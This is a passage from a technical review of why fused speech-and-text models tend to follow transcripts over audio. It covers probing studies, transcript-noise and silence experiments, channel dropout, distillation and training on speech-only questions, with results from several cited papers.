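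Hsu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A spoken word is spread over many tokens that each carry little of its meaning, and the model has trouble combining them into a stable decision. In their measurements, 90% of the attention behind an answer went to 8 tokens for text and 101 for speech. They picked the attention head and layer with the largest difference for each question, so the typical difference must be smaller.

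A direct experiment supports the idea better. Repeating each word in the written questions lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 73.9% to 67.4% with two copies, 57.3% with four and 51.2% with eight. But merging similar speech tokens in the same model gained at most half a point, so it is not an easy fix.

They also report that the information was still present when the model answered spoken questions incorrectly. But their probes predicted only the subject of the question. A vector can encode that a question is about anatomy without encoding the detail that determines the answer.

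This account might explain why the model tends to follow the text when it conflicts with the speech. A clear recording could produce a weak preference for "fifteen", spread over many tokens, while the transcript produces a sharp one for "fifty". Hsu and colleagues didn't test conflicting inputs, so this is a guess.

Their results for Qwen2-Audio seem to contradict the conflict studies. The model scored near chance on the spoken knowledge test, and its speech vectors didn't resemble its text vectors at any depth, which they call "representation failure". Yet the same model got 96% of the English ALME questions right from audio alone. But ALME asks a written question about one detail in a short spoken sentence, while in the knowledge test the whole question and all the options are spoken. A model could pick a number out of a sentence and still represent a long spoken question too poorly to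 retrieve the relevant facts.

### Words survive better than tone

For single words in clear speech, the better explanation is that the speech is present but overruled. The evidence is strongest for the five models in the table above, and the circuit experiments extend it to Ultravox. Billa's fine-tuning of Ultravox also supports this explanation, because text dominance fell after training the language model but not after training the adapter. There is no comparable evidence for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the commercial models in ALME, because outsiders can't inspect their vectors. On a noisy line, though, the encoder might lose a difference as small as the one between "fifteen" and "fifty".

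Models vary much more in how well they preserve information about the voice. Qwen2-Audio's vectors contain the speaker's gender, but the model follows a false description instead. Phi-4's poor results on emotion are consistent with Peng and Nuchged's finding that its encoder loses much of that information. In SpeechCOMET, information about the voice was either missing or overruled, depending on the encoder.

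Many other cues are present but go unused even when no text conflicts with them, so text isn't overruling them. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Peng and colleagues could tell from the last layer, with 96.2% accuracy, which word a speaker had lengthened, but the model's answers were right only 37.1% of the time (chance was 25%). Other cues, such as pitch and stress, were clear in early layers but less clear in later ones.

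They trained small added matrices in the layers where cues faded, using 219 hours of audio. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on questions about stress, intonation and comparisons between segments rose from 34.0% to 78.4%. On the tasks they probed, the model's answers improved by 27 points on average, while the last-layer probes improved by only 11, so the training seems to have worked largely by helping the model use information it already had.

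In *Where Does the Sound Go?*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected five speech encoders to the same language model to test whether the usual encoders cause the problem. Encoders designed to reproduce sound did no better at emotion recognition or sound description than Whisper's encoders, which learned from transcription. Probes were often far more accurate than the models' own answers, even for words. With one Whisper encoder, a probe identified spoken digits with 100% accuracy, compared with 53% for the full model.

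Retraining only the output weights for the answer letters recovered 30 to 42 points of accuracy on average, depending on the encoder. Jo and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that the fault lies in the final step. But those weights act as a linear classifier on the last layer's vectors, so training them is much like training another probe. The recovered accuracy confirms that the information reaches the last layer, but it doesn't show that the original model used it.

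*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) reports that signs of pain in the voice were clearest in early audio vectors and faded in deeper layers, while information from words about pain grew stronger. Some vocal cues lasted to the final layers, but the models didn't use them to infer pain.

All of these models started from pretrained language models, and none of the experiments varied transcript quality during audio training. The experiments can show where text overrides speech in a finished model, but not whether clean transcripts taught the model to prefer text. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a fused system, one on gold transcripts and one on ASR transcripts, and repeating Gao and colleagues' comparison at intervals during training. If clean text causes the neglect, the copy trained on gold transcripts should increasingly follow a wrong transcript on words it still recognises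 from the audio alone.

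## Adding noise at test time and during training

If a fused system relies on its transcripts, errors in the transcripts should lower its accuracy, while noise in the recordings should hardly matter. With enough transcript errors, the system should do worse than a model that receives only the recording. In the earlier example with two noisy numbers, the model trained on clean text shows all three effects. When the variance of the speech noise rises from 1 to 10, the model's error rises only from 0.0098 to 0.0107. When the variance of the text noise rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the error rises from 0.0098 to 0.096. Once the text noise variance exceeds about 0.52, the model does worse than one that receives only speech.

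A swap test replaces a channel completely, while adding noise in steps shows how a system behaves when a channel is only partly wrong, as most ASR transcripts are.

### Emotion recognition with worse and worse transcripts

Li, Bell and Lai (2024), in *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Transcripts*, transcribed the same recordings with eleven speech recognisers of varying quality. They then trained emotion recognisers on the text alone and on the text combined with audio in six ways. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent, for classifying four emotions in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted dialogues.

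| Transcript | Word error rate | Text alone | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0% | 63.2 | 72.7 | 70.5 |
| Whisper, large | 12.3% | 63.0 | 73.0 | 70.7 |
| Whisper, tiny | 27.0% | 59.5 | 71.2 | 68.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0, least training data | 40.3% | 52.8 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

The text model lost 10.4 points when the worst transcripts replaced the gold ones, and the early-fusion model lost 3.6. Adding audio through early fusion improved performance by 9.5 points with gold transcripts and 16.3 with the worst. The audio therefore contributed more when the text was poor, which is the opposite of what a system that neglected speech would show.

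The experiment's design probably explains much of this. The models seem to have been trained on the same kind of transcript they were tested on, so they could adjust to its errors. The audio also contains tone of voice, which is evidence about emotion even when the recogniser gets the words wrong. A model could do well here without recovering any misheard words, so the curve doesn't show whether a model would use speech to correct the caller's "fifty".

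The recordings also stayed the same while the transcripts got worse, whereas a noisy line would degrade both. Li, Bell and Lai left out a collection of television dialogue on which the recognisers had error rates of 30% to 65%, because they considered such poor transcripts impractical for emotion recognition.

They single out cross-attention fusion as relatively robust and say it loses at most 3.5 points. But the accuracies they list for it imply a loss of 4.5 points, the largest among the six methods.

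On a second collection, of podcasts, some fused systems did worse than audio alone. The scores measure agreement with human ratings of emotion, averaged over three kinds of rating, and 1 is perfect. Audio alone scored 0.575 and gold transcripts alone 0.382. With audio and gold transcripts together, early fusion scored 0.613, late fusion 0.545, and a more complicated method called tensor fusion 0.498. The late and tensor fusion scores changed little as the transcripts got worse, so those two systems don't seem to have depended heavily on the text. Adding the text apparently made the audio harder for them to use.

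### Audio-visual recognition, where speech is the favoured channel

In audio-visual speech recognition, a system transcribes speech from sound and video of the speaker's lips. These systems rely more on the sound, because many speech sounds look the same on the lips. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) tested six of them in *Dr. SHAP-AV*. With clean sound, removing the video hardly raised the word error rate, but removing the sound raised it tenfold to a hundredfold in most systems. The two systems that were also trained on video alone performed better without sound than the other four.

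To measure reliance under noise, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the winnings are the log-probability that the recogniser gives to each piece of text it outputs. Suppose the log-probability is −6 with no input, −2 with sound alone, −4 with video alone and −1 with both. Adding the sound first raises it by 4, and adding it after the video raises the log-probability by 3, so the Shapley value of the sound is the average, 3.5. Adding the video raises it by 2 or 1, so the video's value is 1.5. The two values add up to the total rise of 5, and the sound's share is 70%.

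The full method splits sound and video into many short pieces and averages over a random sample of the orders in which one could add them. It then ignores the signs of the values:

audio share = sum of |values| for the sound / sum of |values| for sound and video

On clean speech from TED talks, the audio share was 63% to 73% in five of the recognisers. When Cappellazzo and colleagues added babble (many people talking at once) at ten times the power of the speech, the share fell to between 38% and 46%. In the sixth recogniser, Auto-AVSR, it stayed at about 57%. The researchers conclude that the recognisers adapt to noise but still rely too much on badly corrupted audio.

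The second half of that conclusion is hard to judge without knowing the right audio share. It isn't zero, because even very noisy sound contains some information. The formula also counts a piece of sound that lowers the log-probability the same way as one that raises it. If four pieces change it by 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, they have no net effect but add 2 to the total for sound. Heavy noise could therefore inflate the audio share.

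Cappellazzo and colleagues did not find a higher audio share in sentences with more errors. In the heaviest noise, the share in a recogniser called Omni-AVSR was about 45% whether it transcribed a sentence well or badly. If overreliance on noisy audio caused many of the errors, one would expect a higher share in the badly transcribed sentences.

A different recogniser, Whisper-Flamingo, had the highest audio share under noise, on recordings of BBC programmes. Its share was 94.7% with clean sound and 88.3% in the heaviest noise, compared with 40% on noisy TED talks. The researchers suspect this is because its lip-reading component was trained on TED talks and not on BBC programmes. If they are right, the video was less useful to this recogniser on the BBC recordings, and a high audio share there may have been partly reasonable.

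### Correcting candidate transcripts

In some systems, a speech recogniser produces several candidate transcripts, and a language model writes a single corrected transcript from them. Giving the language model the audio as well, encoded as vectors, could help, but *Denoising GER* (2025) warns that vectors from a noisy recording can make it use less of the useful information in the candidates.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested a similar kind of correction with lip-reading as the second channel. They added noise to the sound and damaged the video, then measured the word error rate in percent:

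| System | Babble | One other voice or more | Music | Everyday noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, no correction | 40.0 | 36.5 | 12.7 | 14.2 | 25.8 |
| Whisper's candidates, corrected | 39.3 | 34.4 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 24.6 |
| The same, with lip-reading vectors | 39.3 | 34.2 | 12.0 | 13.4 | 24.7 |
| Auto-AVSR's candidates, corrected | 18.9 | 39.0 | 17.4 | 18.1 | 23.3 |

Giving the language model lip-reading vectors made almost no difference. With candidates from Auto-AVSR, which had already combined sound and video, the error rate in babble was less than half of Whisper's. So Auto-AVSR's constant audio share in the Shapley analysis doesn't mean it got nothing from the video.

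In music and everyday noise, however, the system with Auto-AVSR did worse than Whisper alone. A poor second channel could cause this, but the two recognisers also differ in their training data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the video.

Kim and colleagues then gave the language model two lists of candidates, one from Whisper and one from a lip-reading model. The lip-reading model alone had an error rate of 39.7%, but it tended to make different mistakes from Whisper. Picking the correct words from both lists would give an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 13.7% from Whisper's list alone. Small networks also labelled each 0.4 seconds of sound and of video as clean, noisy or mixed, whereas FuseST uses a single tag for a whole transcript. With both lists and the labels, the system made up to 57.7% fewer errors than Whisper.

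The language model apparently made better use of lip movements when it received them as words instead of vectors. This fits Billa's finding that GPT-4o and Gemini chose much better between two texts than between text and audio. A fused speech system could similarly receive a second transcript instead of the recording. But two recognisers that work from the same sound may both wrongly write "fifty", whereas errors from sound and from lip-reading usually fall on different words.

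### Silence that changes the answer

Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave six open audio-language models written questions together with unrelated sounds. The sounds were five seconds of silence, faint artificial noise, or recordings of things like rain and animals. Accuracy fell only slightly, but many individual answers changed.

On written arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 79.2% both with and without the silence, but 10.2% of its answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On science questions, silence lowered Phi-4-multimodal's accuracy from 78.8% to 76.3%. About 9.1% of its answers changed from right to wrong and 6.6% from wrong to right. Longer silences and louder noise had larger effects.

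A recording can thus affect a model's answer even when it contains no information about the correct one. This matters for the tests in earlier sections, because if a model's answer changes when an experimenter replaces the recording with silence, that doesn't by itself show that the model had been using the speech.

Some of this instability may have little to do with sound. The researchers also tried adding a sentence telling the models to focus on whichever input was useful. Without any audio, this sentence lowered Qwen's score on the arithmetic problems by 1.4 points, while silence had not lowered it. Adding irrelevant text instead of a sound would show how much of the effect is specific to audio.

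The extra sentence didn't reliably protect the models either. Sampling eight answers and taking the most common one worked better on the arithmetic problems. With this method, silence changed 4.3% of Qwen's answers instead of 10.2%, and the score without audio rose from 79.2% to 85.5%. However, it takes roughly eight times as much computing.

Li, Lin and Lee's results for Phi-4 on science questions are less encouraging than their description of voting as reliable. Voting raised the model's accuracy by 4.9 points without audio but by only 0.8 with everyday sounds, so the loss from everyday sounds grew from 3.4 to 7.5 points, even though fewer answers switched.

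### Training on transcripts with errors

The most direct change to training is to replace some gold transcripts with ASR transcripts. In the two-number example, training on a mix of clean and noisy text greatly reduced the error on noisy text but raised it on clean text. FuseST, which learned from both kinds of transcript, benefited more from speech as the transcripts got worse.

Li, Bell and Lai's results suggest that fairly good ASR transcripts need not be worse than gold ones. With transcripts from the large version of Whisper, all six fusion methods scored slightly higher on IEMOCAP than with gold transcripts, though by at most half a point. But the researchers changed the training and test transcripts together. They don't report how a model trained on gold transcripts does on ASR transcripts, or the reverse, so we can't tell how much changing only the training transcripts would improve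 results on ASR transcripts or worsen them on gold ones.

They also built a system meant to cope with bad transcripts. A language model and a second correction program produce one transcript from the output of all eleven recognisers, and a gate then multiplies text and audio by learned weights that add up to 1. The system was 76.7% accurate on IEMOCAP, compared with 74.7% for the best fusion method on an uncorrected ASR transcript. Since the correction reduced the word error rate from 12.3% to 10.1%, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the gate.

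After training, the published procedure uses the same gate weights for every recording, so the gate can't give the text less weight when a transcript is particularly bad. A gate that computed its weights from each input could do this if the training data included enough bad transcripts.

### Dropping a channel during training

Channel dropout partly or completely removes one channel from some training examples so the model learns to manage with the other. Developers often use it to prepare a system for missing input. The side effect depends on which channel they drop.

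Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, trained audio-visual recognisers on Mandarin conversations in living rooms, with a television on and several people often talking at once. They blanked out video frames during training to prepare the recognisers for missing ones. The table shows the percentage of characters the recognisers got wrong in the test.

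| Training | Complete video | Half the frames missing | No video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 |
| Sound and video, no dropout | 21.14 | 25.57 | 26.65 |
| Dropout in half the examples | 21.72 | 23.37 | 25.64 |
| Dropout in every example | 23.26 | 24.27 | 25.91 |
| Dropout in half the examples, with a teacher | 21.11 | 22.78 | 25.45 |
| The same, with an adapter for missing video | 21.11 | 22.78 | 24.94 |

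When half the video frames were missing, the recogniser trained without dropout did worse than the sound-only one. Dropping frames in half the training examples lowered the error without video by 1.0 point but raised the error with complete video by 0.6 points. When every training example had missing frames, the recogniser lost more than half of its original advantage from video.

Dai and colleagues attribute this drawback to a greater reliance on sound. They blanked out video frames in training to make the recogniser robust to missing video. As they blanked out more frames, its transcripts became more similar to those of the sound-only recogniser, even on complete video, and so did its internal vectors. Blanking out frames also gave the recogniser less video to learn from, which could be part of the reason.

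Their remedy is a form of distillation. The teacher is a recogniser trained on complete video, and it also receives complete video during the student's training. The student receives the same clip with frames missing and is trained to produce similar internal vectors, so it must infer the missing information from the sound and the remaining frames. Compared with the same training without a teacher, this lowered the error by 0.4 to 0.9 points at every level of missing video. It also eliminated the increase in error on complete video.

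For clips with no video, the researchers added small trainable matrices to the part of the network that processes sound and bypassed the part that processes video. The error fell slightly below that of the sound-only recogniser, but the training also included extra, artificially altered recordings. A smaller version trained without them had an error of 25.35%, so the advantage may come from the extra data.

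The teacher method might also suit a fused speech system, though Dai and colleagues did not test this. The teacher would receive the gold transcript and the student a transcript with errors, so the student would have to use the recording to correct the wrong words.

#### Dropping speech or dropping text

*TI-ASU* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applied channel dropout to fused speech-and-text classifiers, dropping the speech to prepare them for cases where a user's recording isn't available for privacy reasons. On IEMOCAP, the ordinary fused classifier scored 71.4 with complete input, and a text-only classifier scored 62.8. When half the test recordings were missing, the classifier trained with dropout scored 66.6, close to the 67.1 one would expect from using the fused classifier when there is a recording and the text-only classifier when there isn't. With 90% missing, it scored 63.8.

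On SLURP's home-assistant commands, classifiers scored 78.3 to 79.0 at identifying what the user wanted when recordings were missing. Text alone scored 78.8 and complete input 80.3, so the recordings added little. Feng and colleagues don't report how the classifiers trained with dropout scored on complete input, so it is unclear whether dropout lowers scores when no recordings are missing.

A separate experiment suggests that the harm can be large. Researchers replaced 95% of the training recordings with zeros, then tested the fused classifier on complete text and speech. Its emotion score was 63.9, barely above the score for text alone. Filling the gaps with synthetic speech instead raised the score to 67.1. The classifier had very few real recordings to learn from, so the zeros may not be the only reason for the low score.

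If a system already neglects speech, dropping text during training should force it to use the recording, while dropping speech would probably make the neglect worse. Dai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which dropping the favoured channel slightly improved performance on complete input, so text dropout seems unlikely to hurt performance when both channels are present. It may not help much with wrong transcripts, though, because the sentiment model of Wang, Xiao and colleagues was often trained without text and still gave misleading text too much weight.

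### Questions that only the sound can answer

Another approach is to train on questions that can't be answered from the words alone. Peng and colleagues did this with their questions about voices, stress and intonation. On questions about stress, intonation and comparisons between segments, adding a recording to its transcript raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by 2.7 points before the training and by 46.0 points afterwards. For Gemma-4 12B, the gain rose from 5.2 to 29.5 points.

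On its own, this training damaged the models' understanding of words. Accuracy on word questions, which a transcript can answer, fell by 10.5 points in Gemma and 5.6 in Qwen. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues added 16,000 questions, mostly about what people said, and penalised the model when its answer probabilities on them moved away from the original model's. Accuracy on word questions then stayed within a point of the original, and the models kept most of what they had gained from the recordings.

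The improvement depended partly on how closely a test resembled the training questions. On seven tests of emotion and sarcasm in conversation, which matched no type of training question, Gemma's accuracy fell by 4.1 points and Qwen's rose by 4.3. None of the tests paired a recording with a deliberately wrong transcript, so it is unclear whether the training would make a model follow the recorded "fifteen" over a written "fifty". Training examples with the wrong number in the transcript, where the right answer depends on the recording, would match that problem more closely.

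### Models that follow speech and ignore text

Training can also produce the reverse problem, in which the model ignores the written instruction. In *Self-Powered LLM Modality Expansion for Large Speech-Text Models*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) connected a speech encoder to the language model Vicuna and trained the combination on recordings with written instructions. When every training example was a transcription task, the model learned to transcribe but failed almost completely at anything else it was instructed to do. The researchers call this "speech anchor bias".

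| Training examples | Word error rate in transcription | Translation (BLEU) | Emotion | Speaker's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription only | 7.8% | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Emotion and intent only | 100% | 0.0 | 71.7 | 99.6 |
| Varied tasks | 3.8% | 17.5 | 51.4 | 47.2 |

The information argument explains the first row. If every training example asks for a transcription, the model can ignore the instruction without raising the loss. The robot models of Lian and colleagues could do the same when each scene had only one task.

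The model in the second row learned two tasks, but it may not have needed the instructions either. The emotion recordings come from a television comedy and the intent recordings are short spoken commands, so the sound alone could identify the task.

To create the varied tasks, Yu and colleagues gave Vicuna the transcripts of ordinary recordings with instructions such as to translate them, continue them or extract keywords. They used Vicuna's answers as the correct outputs for the recordings. Similar recordings now required different outputs depending on the instruction, so the model had to use the text. Performance improved on all the tasks that transcription training had left near zero.

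The specialised model still did better on emotion and intent, the tasks it had trained for. The model with varied training scored 49.4% on a written test of general knowledge, slightly below the original Vicuna's 49.8%. The effect on transcription depended on the language model. When the researchers used Llama 3 instead of Vicuna, varied training raised the word error rate from 40.0% to 50.9%, which they attribute to Llama's tendency to add extra content.

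Vicuna had learned from text long before it received any speech, yet a few thousand hours of recordings were enough to make it ignore written instructions. This is good evidence that language models do not have a fixed preference for text. In these experiments, what the training examples required influenced the model more than its earlier experience with text.

The written text here, however, was an instruction, not a second version of what the speaker said. A model might ignore instructions and still follow a wrong transcript. A closer test would train a fused system on clear recordings paired with transcripts full of errors. If the training data determine which channel the system neglects, it should learn to neglect the transcripts and keep following the speech, even when later tested on correct transcripts and speech too noisy to make out.
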